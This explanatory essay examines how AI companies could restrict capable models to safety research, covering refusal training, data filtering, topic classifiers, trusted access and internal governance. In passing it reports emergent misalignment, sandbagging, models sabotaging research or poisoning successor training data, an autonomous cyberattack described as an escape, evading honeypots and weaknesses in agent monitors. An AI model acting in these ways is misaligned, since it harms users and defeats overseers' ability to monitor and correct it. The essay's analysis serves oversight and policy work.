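A company that cannot remove a skill from a model can train the model not to use it. Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024) compared several ways of doing this in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*. They gave models examples of permitted requests with good answers and examples of forbidden requests with the reply "I cannot answer that." They then tested the models on permitted requests and on forbidden ones, including kinds that had not appeared in training.

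The table gives average refusal rates for a version of the model Mistral 7B that was supposed to do only mathematics and simulated programming tasks. A perfect method would score 0% in the first column and 100% in the other two.

| Method | Permitted requests | Familiar forbidden requests | Unfamiliar forbidden requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction only | 16% | 33% | 28% |
| Training on example replies | 0% | 99% | 52% |
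| Training on pairs of better and worse replies | 1% | 100% | 78% |
| Circuit breakers | 16% | 100% | 96% |
| Example replies, then circuit breakers | 26% | 100% | 64% |
| Separate classifier that reads the model's internal activity | 4% | 100% | 93% |

Circuit breakers are a form of training that keeps a model's internal activity on permitted requests close to what it was, but pushes its activity on forbidden ones in an unrelated direction, so that it can no longer produce a sensible answer to those requests. They resisted prompts designed to get round the restriction better than the other methods did, but Yunis and colleagues found them difficult to tune.

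Telling the model to stay on its subject worked badly. After training on example replies, it refused almost every request of the kinds it had practised refusing, but still answered about half of the forbidden requests of other kinds. It did better when the examples covered more kinds of forbidden request. A company that wanted a safety-only helper would therefore need examples from every part of capability research, including methods nobody has thought of yet.

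The forbidden requests in this test were also easy to tell apart from the permitted ones, since summarising a news article looks nothing like solving a sum. Yunis and colleagues did get models to keep to finer divisions, such as summarising news but no other text. That is encouraging, but the requests still differed visibly. By contrast, a safety team repairing a dishonest model and a pretraining team building the next one might both ask, in the same words, why a training run has become unstable. Neither the model nor software that screens requests can help one team and refuse the other without information beyond the request about who is asking or why.

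### Keeping knowledge out, or taking it out afterwards

A model trained to refuse a task still has the skill, and further training may bring it back into use. Data filtering is meant to prevent the model from learning the subject. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried it on biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets).

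The filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words and kept the others, which were more than 90% of the total. A small AI classifier then read the flagged documents and decided which to remove. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the original training documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and the filtered models did no worse on unrelated subjects. They did no better than chance on the dangerous biology when they had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others.

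O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject. The filtering withstood 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text. According to the study, attackers can consistently undo earlier safeguards within several hundred steps. Circuit breakers soon failed even when the researchers trained the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles.

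That is also the main weakness of unlearning. O'Brien and colleagues quote other researchers who explain that later training usually adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities without removing them. A model may seem in a test to have lost a skill that a little more training would revive. Unlearning methods can also damage skills that developers want to keep.

Filtering is a strong defence against an outsider with a few chips, but a role restriction has to hold against the developer's own staff. The attack on the filtered models took about 17 hours on two chips and used less than a thousandth as much text as their original training. A pretraining team could use far more computing power and text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which filters individual tokens instead of whole documents, suggests that a developer could put the removed material back fairly efficiently,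 although an attacker would find it expensive. This difference is useful to a company that sells models, but it makes a role restriction easier for the company itself to break.

A better measure of a restriction's strength would therefore be the effort needed to reverse it. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) measures this in AI models of biology by training models of several sizes on data with different amounts of filtering, then finding how much computing power is needed to restore the lost ability. Managers could use the same test on a safety helper to learn whether its restriction would delay a determined pretraining team by an afternoon or by months.

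Filtered models can also use information that was left out of their training if someone gives it to them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about dangerous biology, and the filtered models did well when given a passage containing the answer. Circuit breakers reduced this ability, but no combination of defences withstood both further training and access to the passage. A helper that had never read about training methods might likewise be able to use a paper that the pretraining team gave it. But finding a fact in a passage is much easier than running a research project, so the experiment does not show how much of a missing research skill a company could restore this way.

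*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes another approach, a training method that steers unwanted knowledge into a chosen set of parameters that developers can delete. One training run therefore produces both a full model and a restricted one with those parameters removed. A company could give most staff the restricted version and keep the full one for a few approved people. So far the researchers have tested the method only on models with 64 million and 254 million parameters, which are too small for meaningful tests of dangerous abilities.

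### Moonshot's attempt to reduce hacking skill

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot tried to reduce the hacking ability of a very large model. It announced Kimi K3.1 Pro as an open model and promised to publish its weights by 4 November. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* explains that the company made it by giving an earlier model, Kimi K3, much more training. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that the model got steadily better at hacking as this training increased. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security exercises in the reinforcement learning, so it removed both for the public version and kept the general programming tasks.

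Moonshot tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the program and a short hint, and had to make the program run code the model chose, with the usual protections switched on. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a version trained without the cuts to its hacking skills solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version solved 81%, and Kimi K3 solved 33.3%.

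The additional training had therefore raised the score by about 57 points, and the cuts reversed 9.5 points of that gain, or about a sixth. Most of the improvement in hacking apparently came from better general programming ability. Since Moonshot started from a finished model, the cuts also couldn't remove knowledge already in Kimi K3. A developer that filtered the data from the start might have achieved more.

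*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) reports that Moonshot did not want a freely available model to extend the frontier of hacking ability. By its own measurements, the company achieved this modest aim, because a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7% on the same test. Restricting a model to one role requires a much larger effect, because a pretraining team would still want to use a safety helper that kept five sixths of its improvement in capability research.

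### Which safety work needs less machine learning

O'Brien and colleagues could remove dangerous biology knowledge without harming other skills because few other tasks depend on it. Moonshot had a harder problem, since finding flaws in software draws on the same skills as writing it. Separating safety research from capability research is harder still, because both need much the same machine-learning engineering. A filter that removed texts about machine learning would also make the helper much less useful.

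Some safety work needs less of it than the rest:

| Safety work | Machine-learning engineering it needs |
|---|---|
| Theory, such as how an agent could accept being shut down | Little, since most of it is mathematics |
| Evaluation, such as inventing test situations and reading a model's answers | Little, if someone else runs the model |
| Monitoring and computer security | Some, but much of it is ordinary programming |
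| Interpretability | A fair amount, because researchers have to read a model's internal activity and may train small models to analyse it |
| Repairing a model by further training | Nearly everything that capability research needs |

Evaluation looks like the best candidate for a narrow helper. It requires a good understanding of people and of the ways models mislead them, which does little to help anyone train a larger model. A company could remove model-training code and papers on more efficient training from the helper's training data, keep ordinary language and science, and have people or conventional software run the tests. This wouldn't suit every evaluation, since a helper that knew nothing about machine learning could hardly judge whether another model was good at AI research. Theory would need even less engineering, but Wehner ranked it as the hardest area of safety research to speed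 up with AI.

The gain from such a helper would be limited. If evaluation makes up 30% of a safety team's work and the helper does all of it, the team can do only about 1.4 times as much work as before. A helper that could also design and run repairs, as Anthropic's agents did in August 2026, would save far more labour, but it would have to be good at training models.

Filtering for safety can also remove knowledge that a safety researcher needs. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* mentions proposals to leave out texts about alignment and evaluation, such as descriptions of honeypots (tests that tempt a model to misbehave when it thinks nobody is watching). A model that has never read about such tests would find it harder to evade them, but it would also be worse at designing them. A company might train the model without these texts and then supply a few of them for each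 job, since filtered models can still use text they are given. The model would not carry that knowledge into the next job.

### How narrow training can change the whole model

Training a model for a narrow task can also change its behaviour outside that task. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write code with security holes without telling the user. The model then sometimes gave hostile answers to unrelated questions, including that AI should enslave people. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The same code did not have this effect when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The model seems to have learned both how to write such code and something about what kind of assistant would write it.

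This matters for safety helpers because their work often involves producing bad behaviour. A helper might practise writing deceptive answers to test a detector, or build a deliberately misaligned model for others to study. If its training examples showed the deception but not the reason for it, the helper could become less honest in general. Betley's comparison suggests that developers should include the purpose in every example. The restriction itself could also make a helper less honest if developers trained it to do capability research badly while appearing to try, because they would be rewarding it for deceiving the people it works for. Training it to refuse openly would avoid this problem.

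Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the damage is broad but uneven, so a model may answer some questions normally and others badly. They looked for a training schedule that taught the narrow task equally well with less harm elsewhere, but found no strong example. However, they could use the model's internal activity before the narrow training to partly predict which questions it would later answer badly. A company might use such predictions to decide where to test a new helper most heavily.

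Most narrow training does not make a model hostile, and the well-known cases where it did used harmful examples. Milder side effects are common, though. The repairs in Anthropic's August trial made models worse at following instructions, and some of the methods Yunis and colleagues tested made models refuse permitted work. A company that specialises a model therefore cannot assume the new version is as well aligned as the general one, and would have to repeat its alignment tests on it, including tests on subjects it is never supposed to discuss.

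## Blocking requests by topic and admitting users by identity

A company that cannot build a model with only one skill can still control which requests a general model answers and who may send them. AI companies already do both with the models they sell. Anthropic's limit on frontier AI development in Claude Fable 5 is a close precedent for the filter that a role restriction would need.

### From a usage policy to a blocked request

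A usage policy, the list of things customers may not do with a model, is part of a contract. Anthropic's terms of service, for example, forbid customers to use Claude to develop competing models. The contract restrains only people who intend to keep it or fear being caught. To stop the others, the company has to screen each request as it arrives. It does this with a classifier, software that sorts requests into permitted and forbidden ones.

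Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 explains how this works for hacking:

1. A small detector, called a probe, reads the model's internal activity in every conversation.
2. If the probe finds something suspicious, a second AI model examines the conversation. Anthropic trained this model on examples of forbidden exchanges.
3. If the two verdicts together point to a forbidden use, the system blocks the request. In most products it then passes the request to an older, less capable Claude model.

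A classifier can make two kinds of mistake. A false positive blocks a permitted request, as when a student asks why a small training run is slow and the classifier labels the student a rival developer. A false negative lets a forbidden request through, perhaps because it looks like ordinary programming. Making the classifier stricter reduces false negatives but increases false positives.

Which mistake matters more depends on how common forbidden requests are. Suppose that a filter blocks 90% of the requests that belong to capability research and, by mistake, 1% of all the others. The table applies it to a public model, whose customers rarely do such research, and to the research staff of an AI company, who often do:

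| | Customers of a public model | Research staff of an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Requests for capability research | 200 | 4,000 |
| Rightly blocked | 180 | 3,600 |
| Missed | 20 | 400 |
| Wrongly blocked | 9,998 | 60 |

With the public model, 98% of the blocks are mistakes. Among the research staff, fewer than 2% of the blocks are mistakes, but 400 forbidden requests get through, and a single good answer about training methods could be very valuable. The example also overstates how well the filter would work inside the company, because safety and capability requests look much more alike there than among ordinary customers.

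Long tasks are also harder to filter, because their purpose may become clear only gradually. When Anthropic ran Fable 5 on a hacking benchmark, its filter flagged 407 of 410 sessions, but only after an average of 27 turns. A model that works on a research project for days might likewise contribute a good deal before a filter detected the project's purpose.

### The hidden limit in Claude Fable 5

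On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with different safeguards, to a small group of approved partners. The launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), listed three subjects that Fable's new classifiers covered: cybersecurity; biology and chemistry; and distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its output. In the announcement, Anthropic promised to tell users whenever a classifier moved their request to Claude Opus 4.8.

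The 319-page system card described a fourth subject, "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced large language models. Anthropic gave three examples of work that the safeguard covered:

- building pretraining pipelines, the systems that prepare the data and run the first and largest stage of a model's training
- building distributed training infrastructure, which spreads a training run over many chips
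- designing accelerators, the specialised chips that AI runs on

Anthropic gave two main reasons. It worried about speeding up AI development as a whole, and especially about helping developers with weaker safeguards, though it was unsure how severe these risks were. It also argued that a ban in the terms of service slows only the developers who obey it, while a technical limit also affects "the actors most willing to violate these terms".

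The safeguard also mattered for alignment risk. In the card's risk assessment, Anthropic considers whether a misaligned Claude might undermine research at another frontier developer, where Anthropic could monitor it much less closely than it can internally. Anthropic thinks Claude is unlikely to try, but counts the safeguard as further protection because rivals have less reason to use Fable for important research if the model is less helpful to them.

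For the first three subjects, users saw a notice when the system blocked a request. For the fourth, Anthropic initially hid the limit. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) preserves the original wording, which Anthropic has since removed from the card. Fable would still answer, but Anthropic would make the answer less useful by changing the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity, or using a version with a small amount of extra training. Early prototypes of the safeguard had made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly.

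Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, or 300 requests in every million. A filter would have to make very few mistakes, since wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary requests would affect more than thirty times as many. Anthropic expected most of the affected traffic to come from fewer than 0.1% of organisations, so the limit could fall heavily on particular users. It would affect about 30% or more of those organisations' requests if they sent no more than the average number, and about 3% if they sent ten times the average.

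### Why Anthropic made the limit visible

AI researchers objected within hours, and on 10 June Anthropic apologised and promised to make the limit visible. It issued a revised system card the next day. From then on, Anthropic's apps sent flagged requests to Opus 4.8 and notified the user. Developers who used the model through their own software received a refusal with the reason, unless they had arranged for another model to take over.

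Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces Anthropic's explanation of why it first hid the safeguard. People can test a visible safeguard to learn what triggers it, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one could cover a narrower range of requests, which let Anthropic release the model quickly with very few false positives. Anthropic concluded that this had been "the wrong tradeoff" and told Goldman that users might see more false positives while it refined the new classifiers.

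Hiding the limit had been especially awkward for alignment researchers. Many train models, adjust models' internal activity or build software for such experiments, which is all close to frontier development. Several could not tell whether their work would trigger the safeguard, so they hesitated to use Fable at all. A poor answer from Fable could mean that the question was too hard, the idea was bad or Anthropic had weakened the model. A team that used Fable in an experiment could therefore have drawn the wrong conclusion, with no way to find the cause.

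The lack of notice also kept Anthropic from learning about its mistakes, because people cannot report a false positive they don't know about. After Anthropic added a notice, one user was moved to Opus 4.8 while trying to correct the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. The answer was good enough that the user would not have suspected anything without the notice. A user who sees the notice can complain, rephrase the question or take it to another model.

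Secrecy also made people more suspicious that the rule protected Anthropic's lead. A company that restricted its best model to safety research would have more trouble answering a similar suspicion if outsiders could not see when the restriction applied.

Researchers still had difficulties after the limit was made visible. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate the model because its safeguards blocked some of their test questions or sent them to Opus 4.8. This happened with every task on ProgramBench, a programming benchmark. The problems came from Fable's safeguards in general, not only the one on frontier development, but a filter that enforces a role restriction could obstruct outside checks in the same way.

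### How the safeguard developed after June

The safeguard was still in force in September. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says it covers Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. The examples are now distributed training infrastructure, accelerator design and writing kernels (the small programs that carry out a chip's basic calculations) for certain unusual chips. The list no longer includes pretraining pipelines, but it is not meant to be complete.

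Anthropic has also extended the safeguard to a cheaper model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Claude Opus 5.5 passes flagged requests about frontier development to Opus 5, which has no such filter. Whether a request is filtered therefore depends on the model's capability as well as the topic. A company with a role restriction would likewise have to decide whether it applies to each new model, and might exempt older models as better ones arrived.

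The published reason has become more commercial. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for software developers, describes the blocked category as requests that could help people develop competing AI models, which Anthropic's commercial terms restrict. Anthropic warns that harmless machine-learning work can also trigger the filter. It charges for these refusals even when the model has produced no output, to discourage repeated attempts to get round the filter. It justifies the charge by saying there are few false positives, but it also charges alignment researchers whose requests it blocks by mistake.

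Passing a request to an older model also withholds less help than refusing it. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 sped up the training of a small language model by about 70 times on average, and Opus 4.8 by about 33 times. On a task like this, a user whose request falls back to Opus 4.8 still gets roughly half the speed-up. Opus 4.8 often stopped after one round of improvements, so a persistent user might get more from it.

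### What a safety-only filter would have to decide

Anthropic's filter blocks a few fairly distinctive kinds of engineering and allows everything else. A filter enforcing a safety-only rule would have to do the reverse, because the rule permits only one purpose. The company could list permitted work, such as designing honesty tests or analysing their results, and block everything else. Safety researchers would then have to ask for an exception whenever they had a new idea. If the company instead listed forbidden work, new methods of capability research would get through until somebody added them to the list.

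Either list also has the problem that safety and pretraining teams can ask for the same help in the same words. For example, a safety team that wanted to test an honesty repair on the company's largest model would need help with distributed training infrastructure, a subject Anthropic blocks.

The material surrounding a request may give a filter better evidence of the request's purpose. Fable's classifiers examine everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier conversations. Such a filter might therefore detect that a question about an unstable training run came with the code for an honesty experiment. But Anthropic warns that text the user did not write can also trigger a block. For example, a safety researcher who asked the model to review a paper on efficient training might be blocked because of the paper's content.

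The Fable safeguard also appears not to have applied to Anthropic's own staff. They used Mythos 5, which lacks Fable's classifiers, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. A safety-only rule would have to cover the developer's own researchers first, since they have the chips, the data and the earliest access.

### Admitting users by identity

A company that cannot judge the purpose of a request can ask who is making it. Trusted access means giving vetted people or organisations a model, or a less restricted version of it, that others cannot use. The main programmes cover cybersecurity and biology, where the same knowledge helps defenders and attackers:

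| Programme | Who can join | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Project Glasswing | Chosen organisations that protect important software | Mythos models, with cybersecurity safeguards lifted |
| Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | Approved security defenders | Models with fewer limits on security work |
| Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program | Approved organisations and researchers in the life sciences | Mythos 5.1, with safeguards suited to professional research |
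| OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber | People and organisations that verify their identity | Help with defensive security work that OpenAI otherwise limits |
| OpenAI's early access for safety testing | Safety researchers chosen from applicants | Models before their public release |

Project Glasswing began in April 2026, when Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview too good at hacking for general release. Anthropic gave the model to organisations that could use it to find and repair flaws before attackers had anything similar. This resembles safety-first use, but with security defenders instead of alignment researchers. Two months later the public got access to Fable 5, a model of the same class with filters on dangerous subjects.

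OpenAI's programme for safety researchers is closer still to a role restriction. In December 2024 the company invited outside researchers to apply to test its o3 models before release. A longer version could enforce Wehner's proposal to give safety researchers a new model to themselves for a month. The company would open accounts for approved researchers on the first day and for everyone else on the thirtieth. It would not need a classifier to identify safety research.

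Anthropic's early programmes admitted people for one purpose but gave them a model they could use for others. Glasswing's first partners included Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, which protect widely used software but also develop AI models or the chips that run them. Mythos 5 lacked the classifiers that limited Fable, so a partner admitted to look for security flaws could apparently also have asked it about training infrastructure, although the terms of service still forbade this.

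Later programmes match the exemption more closely to the user's work. Life scientists who receive Mythos 5.1 are still subject to all the safeguards that do not concern their field, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 likewise describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as one set of weights with different rules for different users. A company could do the same for alignment research by lifting the filter on frontier development for approved researchers and keeping the filters on hacking and biology, though neither of Anthropic's two verification programmes does this.

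Knowing who is asking also makes a topic filter more useful. Suppose a filter flags 90% of capability requests and also 20% of safety requests, because the two look similar. If 5% of a safety team's requests are for capability research, only about one in five of the team's flagged requests will be. For a pretraining team with 90% capability requests, about 98% of the flags will be correct. The company could block the pretraining team's flagged requests automatically and have a person review the safety team's. Anthropic already takes some account of identity by including "account trust signals" in its efforts to make the filters on its Opus models more accurate.

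### Access for outside safety groups

Outside researchers want access partly because a developer has an interest in a favourable result. In June 2026 Lambert argued in Interconnects that no company should design such safeguards alone, and that companies and public researchers should share what they learn about safety. He also asked for academics and non-profits to have the model without its safeguards. Testers' questions would then no longer be blocked, but the developer or someone else would have to decide which groups qualify.

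Evaluators need time and information from the developer as well as access to the model. METR tested an early version of Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and received a little additional information from Anthropic. The model did so well that the tasks could not establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR thought the model probably could not automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but wrote, in a passage that Anthropic quotes, that a more confident judgement would need more time, more tests and more information from the developer. A safety group that received an account a few days before release could establish little about the model's abilities.

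Selecting users can also exclude useful people. In September Mythos 5.1 was available only to a group of organisations in the United States, and Anthropic was working with the US government to admit others. If a government restricted a safety-only model to its own country's organisations, many of the world's safety researchers could not use it. Companies can check established institutions most easily, so independent researchers and new groups are at a disadvantage even where nationality is no obstacle.

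### What vetting cannot establish

Vetting can confirm a person's name, employer and past work, and check whether the stated project makes sense. It can make users more accountable, since a researcher who breaks the rules may lose access and professional standing. It is quite good at keeping out strangers with no plausible reason to use the model.

Checking users' identities cannot establish what happens to the results. The dual-use leakage described earlier can occur even if every approved researcher describes the project honestly and nobody shares an account. A researcher might also join a pretraining team the following month. Many of the people best qualified to do alignment research work for companies that also build frontier models, so checking their employer does not show whether the company's safety work or its capabilities work will benefit.

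To learn more about how its models are used, a company has to keep records and have somebody read them. With Fable 5, Anthropic began to keep all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, even for business customers, so that it could detect misuse spread over many requests. It promised not to train models on this data. Records like these could show that an approved safety group had spent a week asking about faster pretraining, even if no single request revealed it. They would not show what the group did with the answers afterward.

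Customers disliked the loss of privacy, and Anthropic responded with a system that keeps the data on storage the customer controls. Anthropic says automated checks still look for misuse, but by default the customer's staff do any human review. This may work well against a criminal who has stolen an employee's password, because the customer also wants to catch the intruder. It would work much less well for a safety-only rule, because the organisation reviewing the records might be the one that gained from breaking the rule.

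## Enforcing the restriction inside a company

Topic filters and identity checks mostly restrict customers, but the company's own researchers have the most reason to use a new model to build its successor. They could also retrain a narrow model or switch off a filter. The restriction would therefore depend mainly on company rules, and on whether anyone could make the company follow them.

### Why internal deployment is the hard case

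Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites this case to explain why rules for released models can miss the risks of internal use. According to the guide, internal models often have access to training systems, safety tests and the company's code, while outsiders can hardly examine them.

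The internal models also stay ahead of the public ones. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, calculates from METR's data that Anthropic's internal models led its public ones by an average of about five points on a capability index between late February and late September 2026. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. According to more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions, employees are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all.

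Companies may have less and less reason to release their best models. Delaney and colleagues expect them to hold back models that greatly speed up AI research, because releasing these would help competitors. Patel (2026) adds in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* that releasing a model takes a lot of work that does nothing for AI research, such as building filters, dealing with lawyers and training the model to design slides.

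A safety-only rule would not make the model less dangerous. In July 2026 the AI platform Hugging Face detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems, and OpenAI revealed days later that its models had carried it out. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes this as an escape from internal testing. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) counts alignment and safety research, model evaluation and generating training data among the "privileged tasks" that shape a company's later models. A model restricted to safety research could therefore do lasting damage by sabotaging that research.

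Patel and Brinton conclude that a company should not use a model for AI research if it considers the model too dangerous for the public. Patel argues that if the company's monitors cannot catch the model helping someone make a biological weapon, nobody should trust them to catch it poisoning its successor's training data. An Anthropic spokesperson partly agreed, telling Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The argument is strongest against letting the model build its successor. It is weaker against letting the model test older models on isolated computers, though the model could still do harm if people relied on its results to approve the next one.

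### What a working rule would need

Suppose the company with 1,000 copies of its new model decides to let only the safety team use it. The rule would need at least six parts:

| Part | What the company would do | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Named users | List the people and AI agents that may use the model | Any employee could use it |
| Approved projects | Record each project's question, its experiments and who will receive the results | A safety researcher could help a colleague tune the next model |
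| Separate computing budget | Run the model only on chips set aside for approved projects | Other teams could take the chips that the safety team needs |
| Logs | Record what users ask, what the model does and what runs on the chips | Nobody could reconstruct a breach |
| Someone entitled to refuse | Let a person outside the research and product teams reject or stop a project | The managers who want the next model would grant the exceptions |
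| An outside auditor | Let an outsider compare the logs with the approved projects | The public would have only the company's word |

Stix and colleagues reviewed how other industries regulate dangerous work, such as research on biological agents and new chemicals, and found recurring limits on access and use inside organisations. They recommend that AI companies grant access in tiers based on need and possibly security clearance.

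The separate budget would be the easiest part to check, because a company can tell which account a job runs under more easily than what the job is for. The budget would have to cover both the chips that run the model and the chips for its experiments. Otherwise the safety team might be able to run 300 copies of a model that is excellent at research but have no chips for their experiments.

Logs would help only if somebody read enough of them. Suppose the helper runs 10,000 sessions a month and reviewers read a random 1%. If 100 of the 10,000 sessions include capability research, the reviewers have about a 63% chance of reading at least one of them. If only ten do, the chance is about 10%. The chances of detection are lower still if reviewers sometimes fail to recognise capability research. An AI monitor could read every session, but it would face the same difficulty as a topic filter.

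### What companies disclose about each part

The public knows fairly little about who uses internal models. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, asked five AI companies about their safeguards for broad internal deployment. Four answered the question about specific measures. Two said they give temporary access to helpful-only models, which lack the usual safeguards, to staff who apply with a legitimate research need. That is close to a list of named users, but it covers only helpful-only models. Brinton notes that METR's chart dates Anthropic's internal models by when most employees could use them, which suggests that access to the ordinary versions is broad.

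Companies say more about what they use the models for, though only in general terms. Charnock and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that its researchers used Codex, its coding agent, to monitor and debug the training of new Codex releases, and Anthropic as saying that its staff used Mythos Preview widely in the later stages of that model's development. A safety-only rule would forbid much of this use. Charnock and colleagues want companies to disclose which internal uses they prohibit, and suggest examples such as letting a model alter its own weights or release code without supervision. Such bans cover dangerous actions, but a safety-only rule would also have to forbid work that looks harmless if its purpose isn't safety research.

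Better reporting on computing power might still not reveal whether a company was reserving a share for safety research. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies report how much of their internal AI use runs on internally deployed models. Delaney and colleagues suggest comparing the computing power used for experiments that AI designs with the amount used for experiments that people design. Neither measure separates safety research from capability research. Companies also have a reason to keep such figures private, since a sudden shift towards internal use could alarm competitors and make them hurry. Charnock and colleagues therefore suggest publishing rough figures and giving the details to regulators or trusted outsiders.

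Only one of the four answers to the Future of Life Institute included logging all inputs and outputs from internal use and keeping them for at least 30 days. That might be too short to enforce a role restriction, because a finding by the safety team could go into a training run months later. Anthropic has since set a more ambitious goal of keeping central records of all its critical AI development work and using AI systems to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models. An auditor could use such records to trace a result from a safety project to the next model, but Anthropic has not firmly committed to keeping them.

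Safeguards that exist on paper may also be missing or weak in practice. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports a warning from the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning that companies have often not put internal safeguards in place. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. The result is partly to Anthropic's credit, because a company that invites such tests can fix the weaknesses they reveal.

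The companies' safety policies are more informative about who may reject a project. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve companies. All twelve describe some form of accountability, and eight give conditions for halting development. OpenAI's policy requires safeguards for a model with critical abilities even if the company never releases it. The company's limits on Astra in August 2026 show that such decisions can restrict its own researchers. Anthropic put Mythos Preview through a 24-hour review before internal deployment. But the companies based these decisions on danger, and a role restriction would also require someone with the authority to reject a safe project because it was capability research.

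*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes a stronger version of this power for a hypothetical US government project. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal authority to reject important decisions, such as training a new model. The project would have its own auditors, and a separate team would estimate the risks so that the people managing them did not judge their own work. Staff could dispute a decision anonymously through a representative, and the process would have to resolve the dispute. The project would also need a research plan for using automated researchers to improve safety. A company could copy this structure, but it could also abolish the board unless a law prevented it.

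### How much an outside auditor can see

METR's work at Anthropic comes closest to the audit that a role restriction would need. In 2025 Anthropic gave METR an unredacted report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work, and a draft of its internal criticism of that report. In 2026 METR studied staffing, computing power and the performance of unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. But Lorica notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. METR was also investigating the pace of research, not whether each team used the models for permitted work.

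Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The concern is reasonable, because publishing the logs of a safety-only model could itself cause leakage. But the company can't resolve it by deciding alone what the public learns. METR at least had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence and to say whether METR's conclusions depended on that evidence.

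One case shows how much an outsider with access can add. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, the company said that AI had sped up its research substantially but had not yet doubled its pace. In the private version, its central estimate was a speed-up of just under two times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement was defensible, but someone enforcing a limit on capability research would have wanted to know how close the company was to doubling its pace.

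Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) goes further and argues for giving outside evaluators the same access as employees. Outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. That would have been too late to prevent the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. It would also be too late to find out whether a company had used a safety-only model to design the next one. An embedded auditor could see this as it happened, but would still need someone with the power to stop it.

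### OpenAI's promised fifth

OpenAI reserved a share of compute for its Superalignment team without these parts, promising "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reports that the team never received anything close to that amount, according to about half a dozen people familiar with its work.

The promise did not specify a schedule. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or very little until the fourth. To see how much this matters, suppose that OpenAI had 100 chips at the time of the promise and doubled its total every year. The table shows the share of all its chips that the team would have received:

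| Reading of the promise | Year 1 (100 chips) | Year 2 (200) | Year 3 (400) | Year 4 (800) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 chips every year | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 5 chips every year | 5% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| 1 chip for three years, then 17 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 2.1% |

Even on the most generous reading, the promise covered only the computing power that OpenAI had already secured, so the team's share of the total would have shrunk quickly as the company acquired more. On the least generous reading, the team could not have shown that the company had broken the promise until the fourth year. A promise to reserve computing power therefore needs a schedule as well as a unit of measurement, and the amount reserved has to grow with the company if it is meant to keep safety research from falling behind.

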